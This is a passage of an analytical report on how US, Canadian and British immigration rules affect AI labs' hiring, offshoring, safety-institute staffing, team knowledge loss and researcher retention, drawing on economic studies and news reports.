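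In August the White House completed a framework for reviewing new models before release. The framework is voluntary and the White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether it covers foreign staff. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September the administration asked the two companies not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until American officials had reviewed them. As of December 2026, no general rule appears to bar foreign employees of American labs from frontier models.

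### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's share filing of 26 October told investors that some government bodies might target the company "disproportionately or selectively" over its views on AI policy. The possible actions it listed included investigations, licensing restrictions and "targeted immigration or visa actions", as Rahman reports. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the filing's other immigration warning, about recruiting and keeping staff, covered policy in any country, not only the United States.

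Anthropic disclosed these as risks, and neither Rahman nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that any employee has lost a visa because of the company's opinions. A company selling shares has to tell investors what could seriously harm its business and can be sued for leaving something out, so filings list many things that may never happen. Anthropic's also mentions that the government could nationalise its technology. Anthropic also has an interest in the wider debate over visas. In 2023 it told DHS that it was hard to hire AI experts because of a shortage of qualified Americans and the limits of the H-1B system.

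The June order restricted access to models and left immigration status alone, so it was not the kind of event the visa warning is about. It still makes the warning more credible, because it showed that the government was prepared to single out Anthropic with a measure that affected its foreign staff within hours. The government has also singled out employers through the immigration system, as when it shut Microsoft and seven other companies out of PERM.

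## Canada and the research offices that companies open abroad

A company that cannot get an American visa for someone can hire somebody else, leave the job unfilled, or employ that person in another country. OpenAI apparently chose the third option for Kai Chen, who planned to work from Vancouver after the United States denied her a green card.

The choice depends on how much distance costs the company and how good the next candidate is. Suppose a researcher's work would be worth $1 million a year to a lab in San Francisco and 30 per cent less from abroad. If the best available American would contribute $500,000, the lab gains more by employing the researcher abroad, at $700,000. Now take a programmer whose work would be worth $200,000 in San Francisco or $140,000 from abroad. If an American could contribute $190,000, the company will hire the American. (Both examples ignore differences in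 pay.)

### What multinationals did when visas ran short

The economist Britta Glennon, who also co-wrote the study of AI doctoral students and their advisers, measured how often companies respond to visa restrictions by hiring abroad. Her paper, *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), links H-1B records to confidential government surveys of 2,263 American multinationals. The surveys cover all kinds of industries, and the data end in 2014, before today's frontier labs existed in their present form.

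Her first test uses a sudden fall in the H-1B cap. Congress had raised it to 195,000, more than companies used, but in fiscal 2004 it went back to 65,000. Some companies had relied heavily on H-1B workers and others had never applied for one, so the cut should have affected them very differently. Glennon measured each company's dependence by dividing its H-1B labour condition applications in 2001 by its number of American employees. She then compared the two groups:

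effect of the cut = change in foreign staff at dependent companies − change at companies that had not applied

After 2004, the highly dependent companies increased employment at their existing foreign operations by 27 per cent more than the others did. The effect came from the heaviest users, those with at least 1.6 applications per 100 American employees, and it remained when Glennon left out the fifty largest.

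The two groups' foreign employment had followed similar paths before 2004, and the result held after adjustments for trends in each industry and country. This makes it less likely that dependent companies would have expanded abroad anyway because many were in computing and India's software industry was growing fast. However, the cut followed the dot-com crash, which may have hit dependent companies harder than others in the same industry.

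The second test avoids most of these problems because it uses a random lottery. In April 2007 and April 2008, the government received so many petitions that it allocated all the capped places by lottery. The multinationals in the sample won, on average, 46 per cent of the time in the first year and 53 per cent in the second. Companies that ask for more visas also tend to lose more, so Glennon adjusted for the number of applications. She found that unlucky companies later added about 0.42 foreign jobs for every H-1B position they could not fill.

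If a company seeks ten H-1B workers and gets visas for only five, Glennon estimates that it adds about two jobs abroad. She found no effect on companies' US employment beyond the unfilled positions, so this company grows by seven people instead of ten. Companies already operating in at least 15 countries replaced far more of the lost jobs, adding 0.93 foreign jobs per unfilled position.

These ratios count jobs, so an extra employee in Bangalore might be the engineer who lost the lottery or someone the company had never considered for the American job. The 0.42 may also be too low, because it leaves out new offices in countries where the company had none before, and startups that planned from the beginning to hire abroad. Some labour condition applications never lead to a petition, so Glennon may also have counted as lost some visas that companies did not really want.

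### Where the jobs went

The growth was greatest in India, China and Canada, but it also occurred in other countries. India and China accounted for 85 per cent of H-1B petitions, so companies could hire the same kind of people there that they had wanted to bring to America. Canada probably gained because it is close to the United States and had easier rules for skilled immigrants, so an American company could bring an Indian engineer to Toronto more easily than to Seattle. Glennon could not observe the nationality of the staff in these offices, so this explanation is an inference from where the jobs appeared.

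At existing offices, the whole increase in staff was in research and development, but companies entering a new country added other staff too. Among the 25 countries where American multinationals were most active, the 2004 cut to the H-1B cap made companies that relied heavily on the visa 5 per cent more likely to open in a new country and 10 per cent more likely to start research in one.

People kept out of America may also join foreign companies, but Glennon's data cover only American multinationals. In Brinatti's study of the 2017 tightening of American visa rules, Canadian firms gained workers this way and exported more. According to the Hoover Institution, Gaurav Khanna found that in earlier decades the visa cap kept thousands of computer scientists in India, where they helped build an IT industry whose exports overtook America's in the mid-2000s.

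### Vancouver and the permits for H-1B holders

Microsoft is the standard example of a company using Canada this way. In July 2007, three months after the first of the lotteries Glennon studied, it announced a development centre in the Vancouver area and gave American immigration problems as one reason. Vancouver is in the same time zone as Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and a few hours away by road. Other companies later threatened to do something similar. An earlier draft of the offshoring study, Glennon (2019), quotes the data-backup company Carbonite saying it would "staff up" in Canada and Europe if it could not get people into the United States.

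A company can also employ people at a foreign office until they qualify for an L-1 transfer to the United States. A small startup whose only office is in San Francisco cannot do this, and neither can most safety nonprofits.

In July 2023 Canada began recruiting H-1B holders without going through their employers. It offered those living in the United States a three-year open work permit, which let them work anywhere in Canada, according to Mondaq's *Canada Signals New Fast-Track Pathway for H-1B Visa Holders in Budget 2025*. The scheme reached its limit of 10,000 applications in under 48 hours, according to Moving2Canada, a website for immigrants.

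It is much less clear how many people moved. The 10,000 were applications, and an engineer with a good job in California had good reason to get a Canadian permit as insurance and stay where they were. The number of applications is therefore a better measure of how insecure H-1B holders felt than of how many people Canada gained. The scheme covered every occupation, so it is also unclear how many applicants worked in AI.

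An open permit lets a researcher join a startup that has never sponsored anyone, found a company, or resign over a safety dispute without losing the right to stay in Canada. But it doesn't help a lab keep someone it moves to Toronto, because a Canadian AI company such as Cohere could hire that person the next day. The permit also expires, so someone who got a three-year permit in late 2023 would need permanent residence or another permit to stay past late 2026.

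Canada's 2025 budget promised H-1B holders an "accelerated pathway" that was supposed to lead to permanent residence. IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), an immigration department briefing for members of parliament, describes it as a way to attract people in research, healthcare and advanced industries. The same budget set aside C$133.6 million over three years to help doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers move to Canada. By July 2026 the pathway still had no eligibility criteria, application process or launch date, according to Moving2Canada (2026). The site suggests that the government may not want to be seen luring workers from the United States during a trade dispute, though officials have not said so. As of early December, there is still no sign of a launch.

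Most of the open routes depend on an employer. In June 2026 the government announced faster processing for AI professionals, which could mean a work permit in as little as twenty business days. The employer must still pass a labour-market test (Mondaq, *Employer Options For Streamlined Immigration Paths For AI Professionals*). A smaller scheme lets selected fast-growing companies skip that test, and IRCC's *Program delivery update* (2026) extends it to March 2028.

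| Canadian route | Employer tie | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 permit for H-1B holders | None | Closed to new applicants; permits last three years |
| Accelerated route for H-1B holders | Not yet known | Promised in the 2025 budget; apparently not launched |
| Fast track for AI professionals | Needs an employer that passes a labour-market test | Announced in June 2026 |
| Permits for selected fast-growing companies | Yes | Open until March 2028 |

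Canada is also trying to reduce its number of temporary residents. Its latest immigration plan names AI as a priority sector but limits new temporary workers to 220,000 a year, according to MLT Aikins' *Federal Government Announces Its 2027–2029 Immigration Levels Plan* (2026). In February 2026 the government made researchers with Canadian work experience a priority group for permanent residence, but it invited nobody from that group to apply in the first half of the year.

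### How far the offshoring results apply to frontier labs

Google, Meta and Microsoft resemble the most international companies in Glennon's sample, so 0.93 hires abroad per rejected H-1B visa may be a fair first guess for them. OpenAI and Anthropic opened most of their foreign offices only recently, and Glennon's results suggest that companies with less experience abroad find it harder to hire there in place of people they could not bring to America.

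A researcher in Vancouver can run an experiment on chips in a Texas data centre, much as a colleague in San Francisco does. Access to the lab's sensitive work is a harder problem than access to computing hardware. A stolen copy of a model's weights could be worth billions of dollars, and every additional office is another place to protect. A lab might therefore keep its most sensitive projects at headquarters and give people abroad narrower work.

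Moving abroad also does not free a researcher from American export rules. The June order against Anthropic covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, so transferring to another country would not have restored anyone's access to the restricted models. Sending the weights to a foreign office is more clearly an export than showing them to a foreign colleague in California.

People also pass on knowledge by working side by side, such as which training problems are serious and which failed experiments are worth repeating. Glennon gives this as one reason companies prefer to keep research near headquarters. In 2018, 85 per cent of American multinationals' research and development spending was still in the United States. Distance matters most when working hours do not overlap. Vancouver is in the same time zone as San Francisco, while Zurich is nine hours ahead for most of the year.

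All of this might lead a frontier lab to hire fewer people abroad than the companies Glennon studied. But labs also have a stronger reason to hire abroad, because they often want a particular person, such as the inventor of a training method, and may find nobody comparable. A company can more easily replace one of twenty similar programmers. The 0.42 figure could therefore be too high or too low for frontier labs, and no comparable study of them seems to exist.

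### Why labs have opened research offices

The offices that AI companies have opened abroad since 2024 provide little evidence that visas were the reason for opening them. Many, including OpenAI's office in Tokyo, were mainly meant to serve customers. Companies have tended to put research offices where the people they wanted to hire already lived.

In December 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office and opened its own office in the city. Anthropic also built a research group there under Neil Houlsby, who had worked for Google in Zurich. Easy visas were probably not the main attraction, since Switzerland has its own annual quotas for workers from outside Europe. Meta hired away OpenAI's three founding Zurich researchers within about seven months, which suggests that an office built around a few people can quickly lose its purpose.

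Other companies have given similar reasons. Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues, set up in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. It said it had "deep roots" in both places and could recruit leading technical people there. When Google DeepMind announced a research lab in Singapore in 2025, it emphasised the growing importance of AI in Asia. Its headquarters are in London, a much older research centre.

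None of these companies seems to have named American visa rules as a reason for opening an office. They might have kept quiet because public complaints could annoy the government that decides their petitions. But having an office abroad makes the next visa refusal less damaging, as Meta's London office may have done in Zifan Wang's case.

There is better evidence that visas move jobs at ordinary technology companies. *Is America losing Indian talent?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that IBM is ending visa sponsorship for most positions in its largest division and has told affected staff to consider transferring abroad or leave by the end of 2026. The payments company Flywire is considering moving more hiring and development overseas. Glennon's study suggests that companies facing six-figure fees and suspended green card applications would move jobs abroad, although IBM may also want to cut costs.

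### Could limits on immigration slow AI?

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe see an advantage in tighter visa rules. If America admitted fewer skilled immigrants, or barred visa holders from AI work, its labs would have fewer researchers and might progress more slowly, which would give safety research more time to catch up. Supporters add that such rules might be easier to achieve than a ban on AI research by everyone, because governments already restrict what foreigners may do.

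Glennon's results give the argument some support. The average company replaced fewer than half of its lost positions abroad, so visa restrictions did limit its growth. If frontier labs responded the same way, tighter limits would probably slow them somewhat.

The most capable companies are also best able to move jobs abroad. If new limits kept out 80 people who would have built models at large labs and 20 who would have done safety research at small nonprofits, the labs would lose about 6 of their 80 positions at the rate for the most international companies, and would move the rest abroad. At the average rate, the nonprofits would lose about 12 of their 20. That estimate is optimistic, because the average comes from multinationals and few nonprofits have a foreign office. Large labs also employ safety researchers and could move their jobs, so the real gap between losses in safety research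 and model-building would be smaller. Glennon told the Senate Budget Committee that startups are more likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants. Limits could therefore leave AI development more concentrated in a few large companies without slowing those companies much.

Researchers who never reach an American company may still work on AI elsewhere. Some would join Canadian or European companies, and others would stay in China, where they could help a competitor catch up. Anyone who believes American labs are more careful than their rivals would consider this harmful, but someone who thinks all frontier development is equally dangerous would care only about the total number of researchers doing it, which would fall by less than the number of visas refused.

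A narrower rule could bar visa holders from building more capable models but exempt safety research. Officials would have to separate two kinds of work that labs often combine. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some respects and also much more useful. "AI work" is also hard to define, since economists and biologists use machine learning too. If the aim is to slow dangerous development, a limit on training runs would apply to everyone at the lab, whatever their nationality, and would leave foreign safety researchers free to come.

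Immigration restrictions on workers other than AI researchers could speed up automation. In *People Over Robots* (2023), the development economist Lant Pritchett argued that companies invest in labour-saving machines partly because they cannot recruit willing workers from poorer countries. His main example was long-haul truck drivers, so his argument is about demand for automation, not the supply of AI researchers.

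Another proposal from the same debates is to make it easier for Chinese researchers to immigrate to countries with modest AI industries, such as Canada or Australia. This might slow China without speeding up the United States, but only if the researchers would otherwise have stayed in China. If they would have gone to the United States, Canada would be drawing them away from American labs, including from safety work there. Moving to Canada also may not keep researchers out of frontier research, because someone in Toronto or Vancouver can work for an American lab without moving again.

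## Britain: visas with and without an employer, and the AI Security Institute

Britain's Global Talent visa, like Canada's 2023 permit for H-1B holders, does not tie its holder to an employer. It opened in February 2020 and is for leaders and potential leaders in research, digital technology and the arts. The usual alternative, the Skilled Worker visa, requires a sponsoring employer. Neither has an annual cap, so a strong researcher with an offer from Google DeepMind in London may be able to choose between them.

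### What each visa costs and allows

Applicants for a Skilled Worker visa need a job in an eligible occupation with an employer that the Home Office, the interior ministry, has licensed as a sponsor. The job must normally pay at least £41,700 or the going rate for the occupation, whichever is higher, though some recent graduates and people with doctorates can qualify on less. The Global Talent visa has no salary threshold. Applicants need either a prize on the government's list or an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

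| | Skilled Worker | Global Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 5 years, renewable | 1 to 5 years, as the applicant chooses; renewable |
| Applicant's cost for 5 years, from abroad | £6,793 | About £5,950 |
| Employer's cost for 5 years | £7,125 for a large employer | None |
| After leaving a job | Usually 60 days to find a new sponsor, change visa or leave | No effect on the right to stay |
| Settlement, December 2026 | After 5 years | After 3 or 5 years, depending on the field and type of endorsement |

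Most of the applicant's cost is the health surcharge of £1,035 a year, paid in advance. The Skilled Worker figure also includes the £1,618 application fee given in NHS Employers' *Increases to visa fees announced* (2026). The government's guide, *Apply for the Global Talent visa*, lists that visa's fee as £766. A 6.5 per cent rise, like the one for Skilled Workers in April 2026, would add about £50. A partner also pays a fee and surcharge.

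The employer pays £525 for a sponsorship certificate and £1,320 a year for the Immigration Skills Charge, which it cannot legally pass on to the worker. Small companies and charities pay a lower charge, so a safety nonprofit would owe less than DeepMind.

When a Skilled Worker leaves a job, the employer has to tell the Home Office, which then normally cuts the person's permission to 60 days. This resembles the American grace period, but the 60 days generally start with the Home Office's decision, so the worker may have longer in practice. To join another company, a Skilled Worker needs a new certificate and a new grant of permission before starting. A Global Talent holder can change employers immediately, work for two at once, or live on savings while setting up a company.

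### The road to settlement

Settlement, also called indefinite leave to remain, is Britain's equivalent of a green card. There is no queue by country of birth, so an Indian researcher waits no longer than a Canadian. Skilled Workers must still have a sponsor when they apply for settlement, so they remain tied to an employer until then. Researchers endorsed by the science academies can apply after three years on a Global Talent visa.

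In November 2025 the government proposed changing these periods under a system it calls earned settlement, and on 2 November 2026 it confirmed that the standard wait would rise from five years to ten, according to the Home Office's *Earned settlement*. People could settle after five years if they earned at least £50,271 in three of the five years before applying, or after three years if they earned £125,141 in three of the four years before applying. A "highest talent" group would also wait three years. The government has not defined this group, but Vanessa Ganguin Immigration Law expects it to include Global Talent (*Earned Settlement*, 2026).

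None of this is law yet. Richmond Chambers' *Earned Settlement* (2026) reports that the first rule changes are likely in December, with the reforms taking effect in stages during 2027. Most people already in Britain would come under the new rules, according to Withers' *Major Changes To UK Indefinite Leave To Remain ('ILR') Confirmed* (2026). The government has already enacted a higher standard of English for settlement, which applies to both visas from 26 March 2027.

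| Researcher | Wait now | Wait under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled Worker at a university, £45,000 | 5 years | 10 years, unless the job is on a list of protected education posts |
| Skilled Worker at a startup, £80,000 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Skilled Worker at a frontier lab, £150,000 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Global Talent, science academy endorsement | 3 years | Probably 3 years |

A well-paid lab researcher would therefore no longer have to give up the employer's sponsorship to settle quickly. The university researcher would lose most. At present prices, ten years of Skilled Worker visas and surcharges would cost £13,833, and the Migration Observatory, a research centre at Oxford, puts the settlement fee at a further £3,226. The researcher would also have to keep finding sponsors for a decade, in a profession where many contracts last two or three years.

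### Do Global Talent holders behave differently?

The Home Office granted 12,243 Global Talent visas in the three years to April 2023. It issued 6,655 in 2025, no more than in recent years, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026). Applications on the standard endorsement route rose from 2,700 in 2020 to 9,400 in 2025, but endorsement is only the first stage, and many applicants fail it.

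The main evaluation, *Global Talent visa evaluation* (Ames, Jensen and colleagues, 2024), combines a Home Office survey of 4,025 visa holders in the summer of 2023 with 35 interviews. Two-thirds of the holders worked in academia. Five per cent mentioned having started a business, compared with 21 per cent of those endorsed by Tech Nation, the body for digital technology. These figures probably undercount founders, because they come from an open question about people's main contribution to Britain, and a founder could have described something else.

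The evaluation's only evidence on job changes comes from interviews. One researcher whose Royal Society fellowship had ended joined a technology startup while continuing to supervise students at a university. Another had switched from a Skilled Worker visa and then used the new freedom to move to a semiconductor centre. These cases show that some holders use the visa's flexibility to change jobs, but not how often.

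There is also no stay rate for Global Talent. Of the holders surveyed, 74 per cent had settled, were applying for settlement or planned to apply. That figure measures intention among respondents to a survey sent mostly to holders still in Britain. The closest official figures are in the Migration Advisory Committee's *Who stays, who leaves?* (2026), which covers only the Skilled Worker visa and its predecessors. The committee, which advises the government, found that 74 per cent of people who started on these visas in 2014 still had valid status five years later, as did 85 per cent of those who started in 2019.

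Researchers stayed less often. The committee's breakdown by industry implies a five-year stay rate of about 65 per cent in education, where nearly all the large employers are universities, compared with about 79 per cent in information and communications. The committee suggests short academic contracts and researchers' greater mobility as reasons. All of these rates count people as staying until their permission runs out, even if they left earlier.

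The 74 per cent who intend to settle cannot fairly be compared with the 65 per cent who stayed in education. The first figure measures plans and the second measures what people did, and the two groups chose different visas for reasons that also affect what they did next. An engineer who already intends to found a company has a strong reason to choose Global Talent, since a Skilled Worker cannot easily be self-employed. The 21 per cent of Tech Nation holders who started businesses must include many such people, and without the visa they might have started the same businesses elsewhere, such as in Toronto. Endorsement also selects people with strong records, who could find work in many countries.

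The survey gives some idea of how large this problem is. 43 per cent of holders said they would have come to Britain on another visa if Global Talent had not existed, and 33 per cent said they would have applied to another country, most often the United States or Canada. If these answers are taken at face value, at least two in five holders would have come without the visa, although it may have changed what they did afterwards.

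Global Talent visa holders earn less than Skilled Worker visa holders on average, but about the same within an industry, according to *Migration Advisory Committee Makes Recommendations On The Future Of The Global Talent* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the committee's November review. The model of employer ties would predict higher pay for Global Talent holders because they are free to leave their employer. These figures show no obvious premium, though differences in who gets each visa could be hiding one.

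A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won endorsement with those who narrowly missed it, because the two groups should be similar. The Home Office is not yet in a good position to run this test, since the committee had to ask it in the same review to start recording which body had endorsed each applicant.

### Working at the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and recruits from the same small pool of researchers as the labs whose models it tests. As a government body, it has to consider a candidate's nationality and past residence as well as their visa.

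Under the civil service's standard rules, most posts are open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and some Europeans with settled status. An Indian researcher on a Global Talent visa would therefore qualify, but an American or Chinese colleague on the same visa would not. But in its 2025 notices for technical jobs, AISI said it might be able to hire people of any nationality and encouraged them to apply even if they fell outside the standard rules.

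An offer from AISI to a researcher abroad may not come with visa sponsorship. The department holds a licence to sponsor Skilled Workers, but it has warned in general recruitment notices that it can use the licence only for certain roles. A researcher who can get an endorsement for a Global Talent visa does not need a sponsor.

Neither visa helps with security clearance. The 2025 notices required a basic check of identity, criminal record and right to work before anyone could start, and stated a strong preference for people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. Some posts needed a higher clearance. British vetting officials normally expect about three years' residence in the country for the counter-terrorist check, five for the fuller security check and ten for the highest level, because they find it hard to investigate time spent abroad. They can make exceptions.

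Suppose a researcher moves from California to London in January 2027 on a Global Talent visa. By January 2030 she could have permanent residence and would just meet the usual residence requirement for a counter-terrorist check, but she would normally have to wait until 2032 for the fuller check. In the meantime she could test models at AISI but might have to stay out of work that drew on classified intelligence. The residence test also applies to British citizens, so those who have spent their careers in San Francisco can face the same difficulty.

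#### When the contract ends first

The civil service hires people permanently or for fixed terms, and takes others on secondment from universities and companies. AISI grew out of a temporary taskforce set up in 2023, and two of its research directors, Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield, were Oxford academics. AISI does not appear to publish its staff turnover or the proportion of its staff on fixed terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it loses people faster than the labs do.

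The Home Office grants a Skilled Worker visa that lasts until shortly after the end date on the sponsorship certificate, so a researcher on a two-year contract gets a visa of about two years, even though the law allows five. If the employer renews the contract late, the researcher may have to start looking for another sponsor while still hoping to stay with the current one.

A Global Talent holder on the same contract could have three years left on a five-year visa when the job ended. She could stay in London and join DeepMind, but AISI would still lose her on the same day as the sponsored colleague. A longer visa therefore does little to keep a team together unless the contract is longer too. British staff also leave gaps when their fixed-term contracts end.

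Some people mistakenly apply for shorter visas than they could get. One Global Talent holder told Ames and colleagues' interviewers that they had applied for one year because their fellowship was that long, without realising that the visa could run for longer. In the official data, Skilled Workers' permission most often lapses after three years, the most common length of a first visa. Contracts probably explain much of this pattern too.

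#### The American counterpart

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does similar testing for the US Commerce Department, has less freedom to hire foreigners. Ordinary federal civil service jobs are open only to US citizens and nationals, with narrow exceptions when an agency cannot find a qualified citizen. A green card is generally not enough. A Canadian researcher in San Francisco could test an unreleased model for the company that built it, but would normally need US citizenship to do so as a CAISI employee.

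Hiring only citizens makes CAISI's staff easier to clear for classified work but leaves it with fewer candidates, though it can still work with foreign researchers through outside organisations. AISI can choose from more candidates, but its staff may then wait years for the clearance that some of its work requires.

### Recruiting from the United States

Britain has tried to benefit from America's restrictions. In 2025 the government set up a £54 million fund to bring over up to 80 researchers, or about £675,000 each, and a Global Talent Taskforce under the prime minister's business adviser. After the United States announced its $100,000 H-1B charge that September, think tanks urged ministers to expand the fund, according to City AM's *Global talent visa*. The government has since said it will reimburse visa fees in AI, quantum computing and other advanced technologies.

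So far there is little sign of a result. The flat number of Global Talent visas in 2025 is weak evidence of failure, because the H-1B charge came late in the year and moving a research career takes months. The growth in applications is also weak evidence of success, because the planned settlement changes give foreigners already in Britain a reason to switch to Global Talent. People in the field told the Migration Advisory Committee that these changes had made the visa more attractive. There seems to be no published count of AI researchers who have come from American institutions.

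Those who do come may not stay long. Among the ten largest nationalities on the Skilled Worker route, Americans, Chinese and South Africans were among the least likely to remain. But many researchers in the United States are not American. An Indian engineer who has waited ten years for a green card might value settlement after three years far more than an American would.

The government's wider immigration policy conflicts with its recruitment drive. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports the committee's view that academics and high earners, who already leave more often, may be the most likely to be put off by a longer wait for settlement. The November plan protects high earners and probably Global Talent holders. A junior safety researcher at a university, with too few publications for an endorsement and a salary below £50,271, would get neither protection and could face ten years on employer-sponsored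 visas.

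## What a research team loses when a member has to leave

When a researcher's visa or contract runs out, the team keeps their code, documents and test results but loses the institutional memory that only that person held. Institutional memory is what an organisation knows because particular people still work there, including what nobody wrote down.

Much of the knowledge a team loses when a researcher leaves is about failed experiments. AI researchers publish the experiments that worked and rarely describe the ones they dropped. A team might have abandoned a training method because it didn't work, because a bug spoiled the trial, or because another project needed the chips. Once the person who ran the trial has left, the rest of the team may not remember the reason, and they could repeat a hopeless experiment or overlook a promising one.

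When a safety team loses what a departing member knew about its tests, a model can look safer than it is. Suppose a model usually fails to break into a practice computer network in a test. The tester who built the network knows that it crashed in a third of the runs before the model could start. If she leaves, a successor who sees only the scores could conclude that the model is bad at hacking. The team could also lose her knowledge of why it chose those tasks and which engineer to ask when the software breaks.

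Labs seem to have published little about how they keep such knowledge. The closest account is Anthropic's study of how its employees use its model, Claude. It found that staff now took many questions to Claude first instead of to colleagues, and some reported fewer chances for mentoring. An assistant that can search a team's files is useful after someone leaves, but it cannot give the reason for a decision if nobody recorded it. Junior staff who ask the assistant instead of a colleague may also never learn what that colleague knows.

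### What happens after a collaborator dies

People often leave teams that are already in trouble, so a team's poor results after a departure may have other causes. Economists avoid this problem by studying people who died young and unexpectedly, because such deaths are rarely related to how the work was going.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to compare inventors whose collaborator had died with similar inventors whose collaborators survived. From 4,714 premature deaths, they estimated that after eight years the surviving collaborators earned 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and that their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15 per cent. The effect came from close-knit teams, whose members became more valuable to each other the longer they worked together,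 and not mainly from disruption at the company. A new colleague of equal ability would not bring that shared experience.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 leading academics who died suddenly. Their co-authors' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. According to MIT News, which reported on an earlier draft, collaborations already under way did not suffer, and the decline appeared only several years later. If AI teams respond the same way, a lab could finish its current project on time after losing someone and wrongly conclude that it had lost little. But AI methods change so fast that some of the lost knowledge would soon have been useless anyway.

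The death of a prominent scientist can help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that the scientist's collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but outsiders published markedly more and drew on different earlier research. A frontier lab would get less of this benefit, because outsiders cannot build on work it keeps secret.

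Losing an immigrant may hurt a team more than losing someone born in the country. NBER's *The Outsize Role of Immigrants in US Innovation* reports that collaborators' productivity dropped by 17 per cent after an immigrant inventor died, a larger drop than after a US-born inventor died. One possible reason is that immigrants draw more on foreign technologies, as NBER's *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration* notes, so their colleagues may lose ideas that nobody else on the team can supply.

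### Teams that lost members to visa refusals

In 2017 the US government began refusing far more H-1B extensions, and teams at a large Indian technology company suddenly lost members. In *Loss of Peers and Individual Worker Performance* (2022), Choudhury, Doran and colleagues tracked the performance ratings of the remaining Indian employees in the United States.

The government might have refused weaker workers more often, and weaker workers might have been concentrated in struggling teams. To deal with this, Choudhury and colleagues used the share of each team that had to apply for an extension during the crackdown to predict how many members it would lose. Because the visa has a fixed length, whether someone had to apply then depended on when the government had issued their visa, not on how good they were.

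On average, losing a colleague made almost no difference to the ratings of those who stayed. But when a team lost colleagues from one ethnic group within India, the ratings of the group's remaining members fell by about 2 per cent for each 1 per cent of the team lost. At that rate, losing one such colleague from a team of 20 would lower their ratings by about 10 per cent.

This decline affected only people on atypical tasks and was worst for junior staff, especially those who had lost a supervisor. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that these workers had lost a source of knowledge, not merely a friend who kept them motivated. *Loss of Peers and Individual Worker Performance*, the version published in *Organization Science*, also finds that the result came mainly from small teams and ethnically homogeneous teams.

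The company served business clients and was not an AI lab. Frontier research involves more atypical work than ordinary software projects, so an AI team might lose more. But it might also lose less, because its researchers come from many countries and may depend less on colleagues who share their background. The near-zero average is a reason not to assume that every visa refusal damages a team.

### Warning, handover and contact

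The studies of deaths probably overstate what a team loses when a visa runs out, because the researcher is still alive to answer questions.

| | Warning | Handover | Contact afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden death | None | None | None |
| Visa or green card refusal | The expiry date is clear well ahead, but the decision may come late | Usually possible, and the researcher has little reason to withhold help | Good if the employer can keep the person on abroad |
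| Resignation | As much as the researcher chooses to give | Depends on trust; a lab may cut off access the same day | A former colleague who joins a rival cannot discuss confidential work |

Kai Chen planned to keep working for OpenAI from Canada. Researchers who are refused permission to return while abroad have less opportunity to hand over their work. Zifan Wang was visiting family when he learned that he could not return, so he could not meet with his American colleagues in person before leaving them.

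A rival that recruits several colleagues at once may also gain their working relationship. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied US inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new company, and those who did became more productive. Visa refusals are more likely to scatter a team, because colleagues from different countries have different places to go.

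### Why people leave frontier labs

The most recent retention rates by lab come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of 650 million professionals. They are the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The yearly departure rate in the next table is the constant rate that would produce each two-year rate. The data company Zeki calculated the last column, hires per departure among researchers and advanced engineers, for Nolan's (2026) *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

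| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied yearly departures | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

Hires per departure does not measure retention, because a lab that doubles in size will have a high ratio even if many people leave. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to 2, which could reflect more departures, slower hiring or both. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, gives more direct evidence of the lab's losses. It had 29 authors, and 13 have left since it appeared in 2021. That is about 11 per cent a year, close to SignalFire's figure for the whole lab. DeepMind has also moved most of the 29 to other work, although a colleague on another project is much easier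 to consult than someone who has left for a rival.

SignalFire's figures predate the summer of 2025, when Meta recruited aggressively from rivals to staff its new superintelligence unit. OODA Loop reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often personally made offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not match such offers because that would be unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta had not approached. Even before that summer, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, according to Fortune (2025).

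Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of generous offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. Nolan does not report visas as a reason for leaving.

Nor do they appear among the reasons that well-known safety researchers have given:

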